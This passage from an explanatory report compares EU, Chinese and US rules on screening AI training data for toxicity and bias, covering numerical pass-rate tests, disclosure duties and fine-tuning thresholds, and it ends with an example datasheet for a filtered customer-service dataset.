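3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
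6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The fourth condition would probably stop a company from sending such records to an outside scoring service, so the company would need a classifier it can run itself. The first condition may rule out using real people's data to check a classifier for bias, because invented sentence pairs can serve that purpose.

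Article 4a replaced a narrower permission that covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new article also covers companies that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The European Union states that the permission does not require these companies to look for bias. They may use the data only where strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

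The permission already applies, but the duty in Article 10 does not yet. The EU arranged this so that providers could prepare. A separate proposal would amend the data protection law itself, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described it as still under negotiation.

### The training-content summary

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission. The template covers the main datasets, the largest websites the provider scraped and the measures it took to remove illegal content. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is an example.

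The summary is of limited use for judging a toxicity filter. Much abusive text is legal, and the template does not require thresholds, error rates or removal rates by group. A provider can therefore complete it without disclosing whether its filter removes more text about some groups than others.

Providers of new models have had to publish a summary since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish one.

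### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the line at one third of the computation used to train the original. A common estimate of that computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the phone company fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model that was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Its 50,000 transcripts average 1,000 tokens each, and it trains on them three times, for a total of 150 million tokens. The model's size doesn't change, so the company can compare computation by comparing token counts. Fine-tuning used 1/80,000 of the original computation, far below the one-third threshold. Even a company that exceeded that threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it added.

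The test for high-risk systems is different and depends mainly on use. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the phone company started using its customer-service model to rank job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system even without further fine-tuning. It would then have to meet Article 10 once that article applies.

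A company that turns another provider's system into a high-risk one rarely has access to the pretraining corpus. The amended Article 25 helps by requiring the original provider to share technical documentation and known limitations and to give access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it clearly states that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company planning to do so should check for this statement before choosing a supplier.

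### China's numerical tests

China's binding rules are the Interim Measures of 2023. They require companies to prevent discrimination at several stages, including the selection of training data, but the numbers come from supporting standards. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matches an early draft's rules on data content to Articles 4 and 7 of the Measures.

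National Technical Committee 260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003, came first and called for companies to assess themselves against its tests and submit the results when registering a service with the regulator. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, followed and is now a national standard. A catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), lists the standard as recommended, but the standard also supports the registration process, so companies offering a public chatbot in China have a strong reason to follow it.

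The checks on training data run in this order:

1. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, check a random sample. If over 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", do not collect it.
2. Check a sample again after collection, with the same limit.
3. Filter all the data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
4. Have people read at least 4,000 random items. At least 96% must be acceptable.
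5. Run keywords or classifiers on at least 10% of the data. At least 98% must be acceptable.

The keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries, and the company should update it at least once a week.

TC260-003 put the pass rates in its main text as requirements and called for 4,000 items from the whole corpus. The newer standard calls for 4,000 items from each type of data, such as text or images, but moves steps 4 and 5 and the size of the keyword library to an appendix "for reference". It keeps the 5% limit on sources in the main text.

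The rule for fine-tuning data is stricter. If a manual check of a batch of annotated examples finds any illegal or unhealthy content, the company must discard the whole batch.

### How well the tests work

The manual test, which allows 160 unacceptable items out of 4,000, distinguishes fairly well between good and bad corpora. A corpus in which 5% of items are unacceptable would average 200 such items and have about a 0.2% chance of passing, while one with 3.5% would average 140 and pass about 96% of the time. These figures assume that reviewers agree on what is unacceptable, which the studies of human annotators give reason to doubt.

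The automatic test is less informative. In the earlier example, 1% of a million documents are toxic and a classifier flags 28,800. That corpus would score 97.1% and fail, although 99% of it is harmless. If the developer deleted everything flagged and ran the same classifier again, the corpus would score 100% with 1,000 toxic documents still in it.

The tests for training data count only the harmful content that remains, so a dataset could pass even if a filter had deleted every page mentioning gay people. For the finished model, however, the standard calls for at least 500 test questions that the model should *not* refuse, including some on ethnicity, gender and health. TC260-003 allowed the model to refuse no more than 5% of such questions.

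### What the Chinese standard targets

"Illegal and unhealthy" content covers 29 risks in four groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, ethnic hatred, pornography | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, occupation, health | 100 |
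| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | None set |

Only part of this list overlaps with what a filter for hate, abuse and profanity targets. The list omits ordinary swearing but includes polite articles that harm the national image. According to the introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard, the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A corpus that passes these tests may therefore be no less hateful than one that fails.

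China's fixed pass rate gives developers a clear target and inspectors something to check, but judging items one at a time misses patterns across them. The courteous office stories in which every woman is an assistant would probably pass. The EU's Article 10 would require a company to look for that pattern if it trained a hiring system on the stories, but it sets no limit on the imbalance, so an inspector would find it harder to prove a breach.

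### Voluntary guidance and disclosure in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. The profile lists harmful bias and hateful or abusive content among the risks of generative AI, and suggests that organisations document how well their training data covers demographic groups, including combinations of characteristics. It sets no pass rates, and following it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the NIST framework that the profile belongs to.

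California's AB 2013 requires a developer that offers generative AI to the public in the state to post a summary of its training data on its website. The summary must cover the sources, the approximate number of data points, the collection period, and whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted works. It must also state whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose.

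A sentence such as "we filtered web text to reduce hateful content" would probably satisfy the item on cleaning. The law doesn't require a company to report how much text the filter removed or whose text it was. It also covers fine-tuning that materially changes what a system can do or how well it performs, so a company that adapts a model for a public chatbot may need its own summary.

### Colorado's narrower law

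Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024, but repealed it before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Civil rights laws still apply, so a company can be liable if its system discriminates.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. A developer must describe to its business customers the system's known limitations and, as far as it knows them, the categories of training data. Developers and their customers must keep records for at least three years. A developer that finds its filter removed most text in one dialect might have to disclose this as a known limitation if it affects the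 system's decisions.

The law exempts routine customer-service triage, so it probably wouldn't cover the phone company's chatbot. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation before suing.

The starting date did not change, despite some opposition. In May, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law. Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least a year after the final rules, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. But the October draft of those rules kept 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date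 on 20 November.

### The federal order and its idea of bias

President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order uses bias to mean partisan or ideological judgements that a developer has deliberately built into a model's answers, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. This differs from Article 10 of the EU AI Act, where bias means a flaw in the data that could harm people or lead to discrimination against them.

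A change to a dataset could therefore reduce bias under one rule and look like bias under the other. Suppose a developer removes negative sentences about a nationality until they make up 1% of the total. An EU inspector might accept this as correcting a skewed portrayal, while a US agency might object if the model then gave evasive answers about that country's war crimes. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

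The order covers federal agencies' purchases, not sales between private companies, and it concerns a model's outputs rather than its training data. A developer that wants to sell in both markets should record why it rebalanced each dataset and test whether the model still answers factual questions correctly.

The dispute also involves state law. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported on a federal proposal that named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

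### A datasheet for a screened dataset

A well-kept datasheet can supply most of the information these rules require. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). It is a list of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. The AI Act mentions datasheets in its list of the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must keep for ten years.

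For screening, the datasheet needs more detail than the general questions call for. The phone company's might look like this, with some figures invented:

| Record | Example entry | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 50,000 customer chats from January 2025 to June 2026, of which 49,500 are in English and 500 in Spanish | Article 10, AB 2013 and Colorado's law all ask about the data used |
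| Filter version | Name, version and digital fingerprint of the classifier, and the date it ran | Lets someone repeat the screening |
| Threshold and action | 0.5 for each message; flagged agents' replies go to a reviewer | Explains why a given text stayed or went |
| Total removed | 150 transcripts (0.3%) | Shows the scale of the cleaning that AB 2013 asks about |
| Removal rate by group | English 140 of 49,500 (0.28%); Spanish 10 of 500 (2%) | Helps with the bias check under Article 10 |
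| Review sample | 300 of 49,600 unflagged transcripts, none harmful; 95% upper bound 1% | Estimates what the filter missed |
| Known gaps | Classifier built for English; no separate Spanish sample; no comparison of refund offers | Article 10 asks for data gaps, and Colorado's law for known limitations |

The company deleted Spanish transcripts about seven times as often as English ones, a problem that isn't visible in the total. The agents may have been ruder in Spanish, or the reviewers may have misread the transcripts. The datasheet should record who reviewed those ten transcripts and whether they speak Spanish.

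Some rules require records for each source as well as for the whole dataset. An assessor using the Chinese standard reviews a random sample of at least 10% of a company's source checks, including what the company did about sources above the 5% limit. The assessor also picks at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself and checks for a record of where and when it got each one. A developer can't easily reconstruct these details later, so the software should save them during collection.

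Article 4a requires a company to delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, so the datasheet should hold the removal rate for each ethnic group but not the ethnicity of any individual. For removed text, the developer can often keep an identifier, the score and the reason for removal instead of the text. With these records, the developer can count how many documents a different threshold would have removed, but can't run a new classifier on them without the text.
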